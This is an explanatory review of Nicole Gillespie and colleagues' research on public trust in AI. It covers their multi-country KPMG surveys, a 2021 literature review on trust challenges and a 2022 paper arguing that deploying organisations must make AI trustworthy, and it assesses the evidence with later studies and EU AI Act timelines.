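# Academic publications on trust in AI by Nicole Gillespie and her colleagues

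## Who are the researchers, and what have they published?

Psychologists, management scholars and information systems researchers who study trust in artificial intelligence (AI) ask why people rely on AI systems or refuse to, and whether they have good reason either way. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and Caitlin Curtis began publishing together on this subject in 2020, when all three were at the University of Queensland in Brisbane. They are best known for large surveys of public attitudes, which they published with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Their less familiar scholarly work includes a literature review, a paper on the duties of organisations that use AI, and several articles and case studies with a wider group of co-authors.

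### The team

Gillespie trained as an organisational psychologist. According to her faculty profile, Melbourne Business School's *Nicole Gillespie*, she is now Professor of Management and Chair in Trust at the University of Melbourne, and an honorary professor at Queensland. Before AI, she studied trust in organisations, particularly how they lose and regain it. In 2009 she and Graham Dietz published an article on trust repair in the *Academy of Management Review*, and in 2014 they and Lockey published a case study of an organisation recovering from a breach of integrity. That background shows in the AI research, which often covers the company or agency running a system as much as the software.

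Lockey has since moved to Melbourne too. In a 2025 news item, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the University of Melbourne describes him as a Research Fellow at its business school and co-leader of that year's survey. Curtis worked at Queensland's business school during the earlier surveys and was first author of the 2022 paper on AI risk. She has also written with Gillespie on trust in science communication.

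Other collaborators vary by topic. Daniel Holm and Ida Asadi Someh co-wrote the 2021 literature review. Tapani Rinta-Kahila led studies of Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, with Someh, Gillespie, Marta Indulska and Shirley Gregor. William Bingley led two papers on "human-centred" AI, and Brad Partridge led research on what skin doctors think of AI tools. Javad Pool joined the survey team for the 17-country study, and Tabi Ward, Alexandria Macdade and Gerard Hassed joined for the 47-country study.

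### What they mean by trust

The team defines trust as the intention to accept vulnerability to a person, organisation or system, based on positive expectations of how it will behave. This definition comes from research on organisations and is narrower than the everyday sense, in which "trust" can mean little more than a good opinion. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI as a willingness to rely on a system's output or to share personal data with it.

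A passenger in an autonomous vehicle trusts it, in this sense, if she is willing to look away from the road because she expects the car to brake for pedestrians. She is vulnerable because she may get hurt if she is wrong. A passenger who admires the engineering but keeps both hands near the wheel does not trust the car.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, means the qualities of the car and the firm behind it that give people good reason to trust them. Researchers usually divide these qualities into ability (the car drives well), benevolence (the maker cares what happens to passengers) and integrity (the maker is honest about known faults). Trust doesn't always match trustworthiness, since people doze off in cars with bad sensors and refuse rides in safe ones.

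A public survey can measure whether people think AI systems are trustworthy, but not whether they are. The 2025 questionnaire had seven questions on trust and nine on perceived trustworthiness. Those nine covered ability and "safe and ethical use", a broader component that includes security, privacy, fairness and avoiding harm. About 58% of respondents saw AI systems as trustworthy, but only 46% were willing to trust them. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the gap to risk, because relying on a system exposes a person to harm and rating it does not. That seems right, but the two sets of answers correlate at 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so respondents apparently distinguish trust from trustworthiness less sharply than the theory does.

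### The four surveys

Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis began the series with *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey of 2,575 Australians in June and July 2020. The 2021 study covered just over 6,000 people in Australia, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany. For the third study, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The fourth covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025.

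All four studies recruited people from research panels, which are groups of people who have signed up to answer surveys. In 2025 the panel company Dynata supplied between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents per country, and the team matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region. Translators put the questionnaire into local languages, and different translators translated it back into English to catch changes in meaning. The researchers excluded people who rushed or failed attention checks.

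The team randomly assigned each respondent to answer about one use of AI: generative AI, AI in health care, AI in human resources, or AI in general. Across all countries, about 12,000 people answered about each use, enough to make worldwide figures statistically reliable, such as the 52% who will trust health care AI. Within a single country, only about 250 people answered about each use, so chance alone can shift a percentage by about six points either way. This makes it unreliable to rank countries with similar percentages on the same question.

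The best-known 2025 result is that 66% of respondents said they intentionally used AI at least every few months, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Trust was lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%).

Gillespie and colleagues describe 54% of people as "wary" of trusting AI. That figure combines the 35% who were unwilling to trust AI with the 19% who chose the midpoint of the scale, neither willing nor unwilling. More people were willing to trust AI (46%) than unwilling. The University of Melbourne's news item wrongly announced that more than half of people globally are unwilling to trust AI.

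### How much weight the surveys can bear

Surveys of this kind are good for describing what large groups of people say they think, and for comparing groups who answered the same questions. Their greatest weakness is that the people who join survey panels may not represent the population. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies contain too many university graduates, and that online respondents there also tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population. Graduates made up 87% of the sample in India, 82% in Egypt, 78% in Nigeria and 76% in China. Trust in AI was also highest in these four countries, and graduates in the survey reported more trust than other respondents, so the national figures for those countries are probably too high.

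The team tested for this by controlling for age and education, and the differences between advanced and emerging economies remained. I would not expect an 18-point gap to disappear entirely with better sampling, but the control only compares similar participants. It cannot account for the views of people who never go online to join a panel.

Another limit is the reliance on self-report. In the 2025 survey, 60% of people believed they could use AI effectively, yet only 39% had any training in it and nearly half did not know that social media platforms use it. Stated willingness to trust has the same weakness, because what people say in a questionnaire may differ from what they do when deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice about a diagnosis or a job applicant. The researchers did not observe respondents making such decisions.

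Each survey also captures a single point in time. Trust and use of AI correlate at 0.48, which could be because trust leads people to use AI, because use builds trust, or because enthusiasm for technology produces both. Gillespie and colleagues warn readers not to infer causes from their data, but they also write of "key drivers" of trust and the "influence" of these drivers. A "driver" in these surveys is best read as something that correlates with trust.

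In the 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share willing to rely on them fell from 52% to 43%. The respondents were different people each time, so the figures cannot show whether individuals changed their minds. The comparison also leaves out generative AI, which the 2022 survey did not ask about. Still, perceived trustworthiness fell in 13 of the 17 countries, which makes a sampling fluke unlikely. The team's explanation, that experience has taught people about AI's limitations, is plausible, but the surveys did not test it.

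### KPMG's part

KPMG has funded and advised on some of this research. Gillespie was KPMG Chair in Trust at Queensland, according to her profile there, UQ Cyber Research Centre's *Professor Nicole Gillespie*. A grant tied to the chair supported the 17-country survey, as did an Australian Government grant to the university's AI Collaboratory. Her title at Melbourne does not include the firm's name, but the connection continues. A Chair in Trust partnership between the university and KPMG Australia funded the 2025 survey, along with KPMG International and the university itself.

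Some KPMG advisers have also been co-authors. Lockey and colleagues named five KPMG advisers in the 2020 Australian report. Three of them, Rossana Bianchi, Ali Akbari and Rita Fentener van Vlissingen, wrote *Achieving Trustworthy AI* with Gillespie and Curtis that year, according to the University of Queensland's list of Gillespie's reports. Akbari also co-wrote the 2023 global report.

The researchers state that the university team led the design, analysis and reporting of the 2025 survey and remained independent. Some findings are awkward for a firm with corporate clients, such as the 2020 finding that only 24% of Australians had high or complete confidence in commercial organisations to develop and use AI. But KPMG also sells advice on AI governance, and the surveys regularly find that people would trust AI more if organisations adopted assurance mechanisms, which are checks meant to show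 that a system is trustworthy. This conflict of interest gives little reason to doubt the percentages, but more reason to examine the choice of questions and the recommendations based on the answers.

### The scholarly publications

The universities and KPMG published the four survey reports themselves, without journal peer review, and the University of Queensland files the earlier ones under "Other Outputs". The reports have DOIs, the permanent identifiers that most articles have, so a DOI doesn't show that a publication is a journal article.

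Journal articles normally go through peer review, in which outside experts assess a manuscript before the editor accepts it. Information systems conferences also commonly review full papers and publish them in proceedings. The editors of a book are usually the main reviewers of its chapters. The table lists the main scholarly work on AI by Gillespie and her co-authors. It draws on her Queensland profile, the University of Melbourne's *Prof Nicole Gillespie* for the 2026 articles, and the bibliography *Nicole M. Gillespie* for the community safety paper.

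| Year | Publication | Venue | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, in *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* | Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences | Conference paper |
| 2021 | Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, on Robodebt | *European Journal of Information Systems* | Journal article |
| 2022 | *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks*, by Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey (2022) | *AI and Ethics* | Journal article |
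| 2023 | Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *Where is the human in human-centered AI?* | *Computers in Human Behavior* | Journal article |
| 2023 | Bingley and colleagues, on AI's social effects on people | *New Ideas in Psychology* | Journal article |
| 2023 | *An AI-Enabled Community Safety Service* | Australasian Conference on Information Systems | Conference paper |
| 2024 | Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, on managing Robodebt's consequences | *Journal of Information Technology Teaching Cases* | Teaching case |
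| 2024 | Lockey and Gillespie, *Understanding trust in artificial intelligence* | *A Research Agenda for Trust* | Book chapter |
| 2024 | Partridge and colleagues, interviews on melanoma detection | *JMIR Dermatology* | Journal article |
| 2025 | Partridge and colleagues, survey of dermatologists | *Australasian Journal of Dermatology* | Journal article |
| 2026 | *Public Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* | *JAMA Network Open* | Journal article |
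| 2026 | *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* | *Information Systems Journal* | Journal article |

The 2023 paper in *Computers in Human Behavior* differs somewhat from the others because it compares people who build AI with people who use it. Bingley and colleagues asked 75 developers and 130 users open-ended questions and sorted the answers by theme. Users cared more about being understood by AI than about understanding it, and AI's social impact mattered more to users' good experiences than to developers' priorities. Because the samples were small, the study is better evidence of what each group brings up unprompted than of how common those views are.

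KPMG supported the surveys, but that isn't evidence that it paid for the papers in the table. The record also includes other partners. For example, the Robodebt researchers issued a 2020 guide for government leaders with the software company SAP. The 2022 paper takes much of its evidence from the five-country survey, so where it agrees with that survey's report, the two count as one source of evidence.

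## What did the 2021 review find about why people trust AI?

In the studies Lockey and colleagues reviewed, people usually trusted an AI system more if it gave explanations, performed well, left the final decision to a human or had some humanlike features. The review did not find one main reason why people trust AI, and each pattern has exceptions. Some of these characteristics raise trust whether or not the system is trustworthy. The team presented the review in January 2021, so its evidence predates ChatGPT and the AI agents that followed.

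### How the team chose its studies

The team searched the databases Web of Science and EBSCO Business Source Complete for "trust" and related words together with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "deep learning". They accepted peer-reviewed articles, conference papers and book chapters from 2000 onwards. They also checked the reference lists of earlier reviews and highly cited papers for more.

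Some exclusions were routine, such as papers on trust funds or on NHS trusts, which run hospitals in England. More importantly, the team excluded papers that confused trust with something else, such as an emotional response to a system or attraction to it. They also dropped empirical papers that mentioned trust without measuring it. That left 102 publications, 71% of them from 2016 or later.

Of the 102 papers reviewed, 58 (57%) were empirical and the rest conceptual. Of the empirical papers, 47 were experiments. Experiments can show that a change in a system causes a change in trust, but most of these asked people to pretend to be users, with little to lose. This is a serious limitation because trust is defined by accepting vulnerability. Lockey and colleagues point out that people may behave differently in a driving simulator than in an autonomous vehicle on the road.

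The search terms were also narrow. They left out "robot", "automation" and "algorithm", which much of the relevant research uses, and following up reference lists probably recovered only part of that research. The team does not report how many records the search returned or how many people screened them. Readers also cannot easily check the selection, because the full list of reviewed articles was available only on request. The paper's reference list happens to have 102 entries, but it mixes background sources with selected articles from the review.

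### The five trust challenges

The team organised the findings around five "trust challenges", their term for features of AI that make trust harder or riskier.

One is a lack of transparency and explainability. Many machine learning systems are too complex for anyone to trace how they reach a particular output, and several experiments found that more transparency increases trust. Military operators, for example, placed more trust in a more transparent AI teammate. But Kizilcec (2016), who studied students using a grading tool, found that the type and amount of information matter. Explaining the grading procedure reduced the loss of trust among students whose grades disappointed them. Showing them the calculation behind their raw grade as well did not help.

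Explanations can also cause overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its performance warrants. In the "copy machine" study by Langer and colleagues (1978), people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. The study tested requests between people, so it is only an analogy for AI, but a plausible explanation for a wrong diagnosis could make the error harder to notice. The person who hears an explanation also may not be the one who benefits from it, as when a bank explains a loan refusal to a customer.

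Later research supports this caution. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. If that is right, differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied a lot between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The estimate is also rough because, by Atf and Lewis's count, 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews, observation and other qualitative methods, which are hard to convert into a correlation. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, an independent review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), also describes the evidence on interpretability as mixed.

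Language models write fluent explanations of their own answers, a complication the 2021 review could not cover. Atf and Lewis cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Accuracy and reliability have a more consistent effect. Trust generally falls as a system's performance gets worse, and early failures may reduce it more than later ones. However, people can only respond to the accuracy they perceive. Moran and colleagues (2013) studied a street game in which teams regularly mistrusted entirely accurate automated advice and often ignored it, despite being told they needed it to progress. By contrast, people in a study by Salem and colleagues (2015) followed instructions from a faulty robot even though they considered it untrustworthy.

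The robot result is an example of the gap between stated trust and behaviour, which could also affect the team's surveys. Everett and colleagues describe a more recent example, a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either.

The third challenge is automation, where a machine does a task without direct human involvement. Longoni and colleagues (2019) found that people were reluctant to use medical care from an AI provider unless the AI only supported a human provider's decision. In finance, however, Heid (2018) found that investors trusted fully automated advisers more than human ones. Novices tend to over-rely on AI, while experts, who are better placed to catch its errors, are generally less willing to trust it.

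*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a later meta-analysis of 440 results from about 76,000 participants, suggests that people are averse to AI on average, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally a small effect. The aversion depended heavily on context and partly on how researchers had set up their studies, so it is risky to generalise from medicine to finance, or from either to AI as a whole.

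Anthropomorphism, or giving a system human-like features, usually raises trust. Waytz and colleagues (2014) found that people trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it had human features. In another experiment, people also lost less trust in a human-like agent than in a machine-like one as performance declined. But people found a very human-like care robot less trustworthy and empathetic than a more mechanical one. The review cites an unrelated paper on patient monitoring for that result, but the description matches Złotowski and colleagues (2016).

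More recently, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined results from more than 119,000 people and also found that human-likeness matters. It was one of several characteristics, along with capability, that affected acceptance of AI. Acceptance is broader than trust, though, and people can accept or trust a system that doesn't work well, such as a car with a friendly voice but poor brakes.

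The evidence is thinnest on mass data extraction, the one-way collection of the large amounts of data that AI systems need. Most of the work was conceptual. Kaur and Rampersad (2018) found that people with fewer privacy concerns about driverless cars trusted them more, but this doesn't show which attitude came first. Kim and colleagues (2018) found that participants were more willing to share private data with a virtual assistant that moved around naturally than with one that spoke but stayed still. Participants were also more confident that the moving assistant would respect their privacy, although movement doesn't affect what happens to the data.

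### Why more trust is not always better

Most of the experiments tested whether some feature raises trust. Lockey and colleagues argue that raising trust is the wrong goal, and can be manipulative, when people have no good reason to trust the system. They recommend studying calibrated trust instead, meaning trust that matches the evidence of how trustworthy a system is.

A design that increases trust isn't necessarily successful. Suppose an explanation makes doctors accept 10% more of a system's recommendations. The explanation has helped if those extra recommendations are correct, but it has caused overtrust if they are mostly wrong. A questionnaire might show higher trust in both cases, so researchers also need to know when the system is right and check whether people rely on it more in those cases. Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, make a similar point about interpretable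 models. Understanding a model may lead people to distrust it, sometimes with good reason.

Everett and colleagues reach the same conclusion five years later. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI too much when making financial decisions, identifying food and distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians. They think it is more important for a system to be trustworthy than for people to trust it.

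### Who is vulnerable to what

The most original part of the 2021 paper is a table that pairs each of the five challenges with each of three stakeholder groups. Domain experts are professionals who work with a system, such as doctors. End users are the people its output directly affects, so a patient is an end user even if she never uses the software. The third group is society as a whole, including regulators.

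The accuracy row shows how the table works. Suppose a hospital uses AI to diagnose skin cancer from photographs, and the system misses more melanomas on dark skin than on light skin. For the dermatologist, the table lists accountability for accurate and fair output, along with legal and reputational risk. She may have to answer for a missed cancer even if she had no way of knowing about the flaw. The patient faces unfair treatment because of skin colour and harm that could include a late diagnosis. The danger to society comes from scale, because if hundreds of hospitals buy the same system, one flaw can worsen an existing health inequality across a whole country.

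These groups need different evidence before they have good reason to trust the system. The dermatologist might want error rates by skin type, while the patient might want to know that a doctor will check the result. An average accuracy figure would satisfy neither. Protecting one group can also create risks for another. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, gives people more control over their data but creates a risk of large fines, which the review treats as a new vulnerability for the professionals responsible for that data.

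The table lists possible risks, but the team did not test it. It does not show how likely or severe each risk is, or whether dermatologists think about liability when deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. It also has no column for developers or the executives who choose to buy a system.

Lockey and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had studied few of the challenges from more than one group's perspective. They called for field experiments and long-running case studies involving several groups, and Gillespie later co-wrote one such case study. Progress across the field seems to have been slow. Krueger, Riedl and colleagues, in *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era*, still had to urge scientists and stakeholders to work across academic boundaries.

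### Familiarity and governance

The review also identifies two factors that support trust across all five challenges. One is familiarity. Studies of pedestrians around autonomous vehicles and of people using Tesla's self-parking feature suggest that experience with a system builds trust. Presumably this depends on how well the system works, since experience with a bad one should reduce trust. The team suspects this happened between its 2022 and 2024 surveys.

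The other support is governance, meaning controls on how organisations develop and use AI. Most of the work the team cites here is conceptual. One argument is that checking a system through good governance may be more efficient than explaining each of its outputs. The main empirical evidence is "a recent national survey", in which beliefs about the adequacy of regulation and governance were the strongest predictor of trust. The reference list shows that this is the team's own 2020 Australian survey with KPMG, so it is not independent confirmation. The result is also a correlation, which could arise because people who already trust AI assume that somebody is regulating it.

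There is some independent evidence that people's trust depends on more than the software. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which Cech and Wagner worked with residents on a tool for tracking personal carbon footprints. Details of the calculations made little difference to the participants, who trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it rather than a profit-seeking company. This single local project suggests that explanations may matter less than who is behind a system.

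### How the review compares with others

The closest comparison is Glikson and Woolley's 2020 review of empirical research, which separates AI by form. They found that trust in robots tends to start low and rise, while trust in virtual agents and in AI embedded in other products more often starts high and falls. The 2021 review has no comparable finding. Lockey and colleagues object that some studies in the earlier review equated trust with liking or with general perceptions of AI, which makes it hard to isolate what causes trust. They define trust more strictly and include conceptual work, so their review is more useful for identifying risks but less useful for predicting how trust develops.

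The strict definition has some support. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a review of experimental methods, found that researchers often don't define trust in their protocols, which makes results hard to compare. But Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can, or even should, fully separate trust from expectations about what a system can do. A strict filter may therefore discard some relevant evidence.

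The 2021 review does not show which factors matter most, because the team did not pool effect sizes, which are standardised measures that can be averaged across studies. Kaplan and colleagues (2023) did pool them in a meta-analysis. According to Everett and colleagues, they found that performance predicted trust in every type of AI they covered, but more strongly for algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. This confirms the 2021 review's finding on accuracy.

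Lockey and Gillespie returned to the subject in "Understanding trust in artificial intelligence: a research agenda", a chapter in Mayer and Mayer's *A Research Agenda for Trust* (2024). The book starts from a 1995 model of trust between people in organisations, and its publisher says the series outlines future research. Other teams have done most of the testing of the 2021 review's conclusions.

According to Everett and colleagues' summary, Dang and Li (2025) reviewed more than 500 studies and found that personality, confidence and experience with technology were among the most consistent predictors of trust. The five challenges concern features of AI, so they leave little room for these differences between people. They also don't treat moral judgement separately. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than human soldiers but which people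 strongly distrust, largely because they see them as less moral.

The evidence is also old. The experiments in the 2021 review tested recommendation tools, robots, simulated vehicles and virtual characters, most of which could do only a narrow task. Everett and colleagues warn that findings about such systems may not apply to the language models people use now. The accuracy finding will probably hold, because people have an obvious reason to care whether a system works. The results on human-likeness are less likely to hold, because the older experiments compared plain systems with versions that had an added face or voice, whereas a modern chatbot converses like a person by default.

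## Why does the 2022 paper say deploying organisations must act?

Curtis and colleagues argue that companies and public bodies must make their own AI systems trustworthy, because laws and public education will not prevent harm on their own. New laws take years, and people can't object to a system they don't know about. An organisation that uses a system can test it, correct it or stop using it much sooner. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's survey figures support less of it than they seem to.

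### How the five conditions combine

Curtis and colleagues compare the situation with AI to a "perfect storm", a phrase Olivier Blanchard applied to the global financial crisis. They describe five conditions that come together, without ranking them: AI systems are powerful but often invisible, the public knows little about them, organisations are deploying them fast, regulation is insufficient, and practice falls short of ethical principles.

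Suppose a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The system, trained on past hiring decisions, marks down people with gaps in their work history, many of them women who took time off to raise children. It is too complex for the retailer to notice the pattern, and it runs in the background, so a rejected applicant sees only a polite email. She doesn't know that employers use AI this way and assumes someone else was better qualified, so she doesn't complain.

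The developer sells the same system to hundreds of other employers, so the applicant may meet the same bias each time she applies to one of them. No regulator makes these employers test the system before using it. Discrimination law may well forbid the result, but she has no evidence to bring a case. The retailer's website lists fairness among its AI principles, yet nobody at the company has compared the rejection rates of men and women.

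Curtis and colleagues describe several ways in which the conditions worsen each other. Hidden systems are harder to regulate, and people who know little about AI can contribute little to debates about regulating it. Fast deployment exposes more people to each error. Most governance frameworks offered only guidance when the paper came out, so organisations could neglect principles such as transparency, which kept the public ignorant. Ethics frameworks can do harm if nobody follows them, because they give the impression that someone is managing the risks.

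The paper's real example of the gap between principles and practice is the Royal Free London hospital trust, which shared patient data with the AI company DeepMind. The data later moved to the United States. Curtis and colleagues mistakenly link the move to Google's acquisition of DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before the data-sharing began, and the 2018 article they cite is about Google taking over DeepMind's health app.

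The five conditions also overlap, so some of the links between them hold almost by definition. Saying that a system is invisible is nearly the same as saying that the public doesn't notice it, and a lack of transparency is one way in which practice falls short of principle.

### What people in five countries said

The paper's figures on public opinion come mainly from the team's 2021 survey of five countries, which found low awareness of AI. Only 62% of respondents had seen, read or heard anything about AI. While 75% used social media, just 41% knew that it uses AI, so at least a third were using AI without knowing it. People were more aware of AI in technologies that talk to them, such as virtual assistants, than in background tools such as email filters.

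The survey is weaker evidence for the other conditions, because it records what people expected or wanted. About 60% thought that mass surveillance, fake online content, cyberattacks and privacy breaches involving AI were each likely to affect large numbers of people within a decade, and 81% expected some form of external regulation. Some 63% either doubted that current safeguards were enough to make AI safe or were unsure, so this figure does not show that most people thought the safeguards inadequate.

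Roughly 95% rated each of seven principles for trustworthy AI as important for trust. The European Commission set out these principles in 2019, and many later ethics frameworks draw on them. The table applies them to the retailer's hiring system.

| EU principle | What it could mean for the hiring system |
| --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | A recruiter can overrule the ranking |
| Technical robustness and safety | The ranking is reliable, and applicants can't easily trick it |
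| Privacy and data governance | The retailer collects only the data it needs and protects it |
| Transparency | Applicants learn that AI ranked them, and on what basis |
| Fairness, non-discrimination and diversity | The retailer checks whether the system marks down any group |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | The retailer considers wider effects, such as shutting parents out of work |
| Accountability | Someone answers for errors and puts them right |

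Such high agreement is not very informative. Few people would tell a researcher that privacy doesn't matter, and respondents could endorse all seven principles without having to choose between, for example, more privacy and a more accurate system.

Between 57% and 66% said assurance mechanisms would make them more willing to use AI. The mechanisms included regular ethical reviews by independent bodies, codes of conduct, ethics certificates and national standards for explainability and transparency.

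### Why law and education are not enough

Curtis and colleagues support both regulation and public education. But they think the law will rarely keep up with the technology, and that even established rules are hard to apply to unusual cases. AI systems and data also cross borders, which limits what any one country's law can do. The paper gives less explanation of why education falls short, though the hiring example suggests a reason. An applicant could take a course on AI and still not know that a system had ranked her.

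Curtis and colleagues therefore ask organisations to put the principles into practice before the law requires it, and to show people that they have. This includes detecting errors early, letting people contest decisions and making someone accountable. The retailer could compare rejection rates for men and women before using the system, and offer rejected applicants a human review. Curtis and colleagues also mention independent audits and algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured checks of a system's likely effects. They warn against leaving all this to technical staff. Gillespie had given businesses similar advice in UQ Business School's *Trust issues* (2021), where she recommended independent ethical review boards.

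Some surgeons have independently reached the same view. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, points out that even a perfectly designed system used by a well-trained surgeon can harm patients if the hospital's oversight is poor. The white paper holds the hospital responsible for that risk. Surgeons have an interest in this conclusion because it moves some of the blame away from them, but the reasoning is sound.

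It is less clear how deployers and developers should share the work. The paper's title names only deploying organisations, but much of the text also covers developers. A small retailer buying a hiring system probably can't inspect how it works. But it can insist on evidence of testing before it buys, and afterwards check the results among its own applicants, which the developer may never see.

The paper discusses the limits of law at length, but it ends by asking for "policy levers", meaning laws that give organisations a reason to act. A law can require an organisation to prove that a system is fair without prescribing every technical detail, and such a law should stay up to date for longer. Curtis and colleagues give the example of the EU's AI Act, then only a proposal, under which organisations would have to show that high-risk systems met its requirements before they could enter the European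 market. They also point out that organisations already have to report on environmental and social issues.

The invisibility of AI is another reason for legal incentives, although the paper does not say so explicitly. If applicants can't tell which employers test their hiring systems, they can't favour the ones that do. An employer who tests voluntarily then pays for the tests and gains little from them.

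### Does the evidence support the argument?

The survey cannot show whether the five conditions make each other worse. That would take data on actual harm, for example on whether biased systems do more damage where people know less about AI.

The best reply is that some of the links are simple multiplication. For example, wide deployment and low awareness do more harm together than either would alone. If a hiring system wrongly rejects 2% of applicants, it harms 200 people out of 10,000, or 20,000 out of a million. If half of those 20,000 find out and get the decision reversed, 10,000 remain wrongly rejected. If only one in a hundred does, 19,800 remain.

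The supposed link between low awareness and weak regulation is harder to defend. Respondents in 2021 knew little about AI, yet most wanted it regulated. In the 2025 survey by Gillespie and colleagues, people with AI training were less likely than others to think regulation was necessary. They also tended to be younger and richer, so training may not be the cause. Still, the result does not support the idea that a better-informed public would demand stricter rules.

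Public doubt about regulation doesn't show that regulation is inadequate, because opinion evidently doesn't follow the law closely. In the 2025 survey, 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. Awareness was lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5%, even though the EU's AI Act had entered into force in August 2024, a few months before the survey. In Germany, the share of people who considered AI regulation adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, although the EU adopted the Act during that period.

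Curtis and colleagues could reply that they also cite academics who criticise regulation for lagging behind the technology. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply in 2024, so the Germans who doubted that they were protected had some reason to. People who have never heard of a law are also unlikely to use any rights it gives them.

The 57–66% figure is weak for a different reason. People can easily say that an ethics certificate would make AI more appealing, but the team did not test whether seeing one changes their behaviour. The 2025 survey also found that far more people use AI than are willing to trust it, so many clearly use it without waiting for reassurance.

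This weakness is common in the field. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and about 12% used survey experiments. They warn that vague use of terms such as "trust" and "acceptance" can lead researchers to confuse their hopes with their findings.

The authors' strongest reply is that their case doesn't depend on stated willingness. An independent review that uncovers bias in a hiring system protects applicants even if it makes nobody keener on AI. What reassures people may also differ from what protects them. When Gillespie and colleagues asked about eight assurance mechanisms in 2025, the right to opt out of having one's data used was the most popular, at 86%. Independent third-party assurance was the least popular, at 74%, although it is probably among the hardest for an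 organisation to fake.

### The five conditions in 2026

The paper appeared six months before ChatGPT. People can now plainly see much of the AI they use, but AI inside other services is still easy to miss. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who did not know that social media uses AI was 44% in the first survey and 46% in the second. The wording of the question may affect these figures, since PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage* reports that 68% of people in another survey believed social media companies used AI frequently.

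The 2022 paper reported that 82% of people in the five countries wanted to learn more about AI. In the 2025 survey, interest was only 59–67% in a group of countries that included Australia, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. If the questions are comparable, public education has become less promising as a remedy since 2022, which strengthens the case for making organisations responsible.

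Deployment has continued to speed up. Zurich's *Embracing AI in a perfect storm* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations used AI, up from 55% in 2023, though most organisations are still at an early stage. Safeguards have not kept pace. According to ISACA's *The new role of the chief artificial intelligence risk officer*, a 2025 study by Accenture and the World Economic Forum found that only 37% of organisations adopting AI tools had a process for assessing their security. Security is only part of one of the seven principles, but companies have an obvious commercial reason to take it seriously.

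Many employees now also use AI that their employer never chose. Gillespie and colleagues found that most people who use AI at work rely on free public tools, and almost half admit to breaking company policy, for example by uploading sensitive information. Only two in five say their organisation has a policy on generative AI. The 2022 paper is mostly about organisations that decide to deploy a system. A manager who pastes applicants' CVs into a public chatbot has in effect deployed AI without the company deciding to, so checks on officially approved systems would miss this use.

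Regulation has changed the most, at least in the EU. According to the law firm CMS, the AI Act's bans on certain practices and its AI literacy rules have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act places duties on deployers as well as developers, much as Curtis and colleagues wanted.

But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys start on 2 August 2028. CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

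The delay supports the paper's claim that law is slow, since the high-risk duties will begin more than six years after the Commission proposed them. It also shows a problem with the "policy lever" that the paper favours, because a law requiring organisations to prove their systems are trustworthy works poorly until someone has decided what counts as proof.

According to the National Law Review, some transparency rules did take effect in August 2026. Organisations must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, label deepfakes, and notify people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. There is public support for broader disclosure requirements. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), 79% agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI.

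None of these disclosure rules would obviously help the rejected applicant, because she never interacts with the system that ranks her. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but the AI Act's specific duties for hiring systems do not begin until December 2027. Germany is the only EU country in the 2021 survey. For now, the retailer and the developer largely determine whether anyone tests the system for bias.

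## What have later studies found about what supports trust?

In surveys, people say they would trust AI more if organisations monitored it, let humans overrule it and accepted outside checks. An Australian government agency did all of this and satisfied some of its critics. But the surveys record what people think would reassure them, and the researchers chose the agency because its system was already well regarded. Neither kind of study shows how much trust any single measure creates.

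### Surveys in 17 countries

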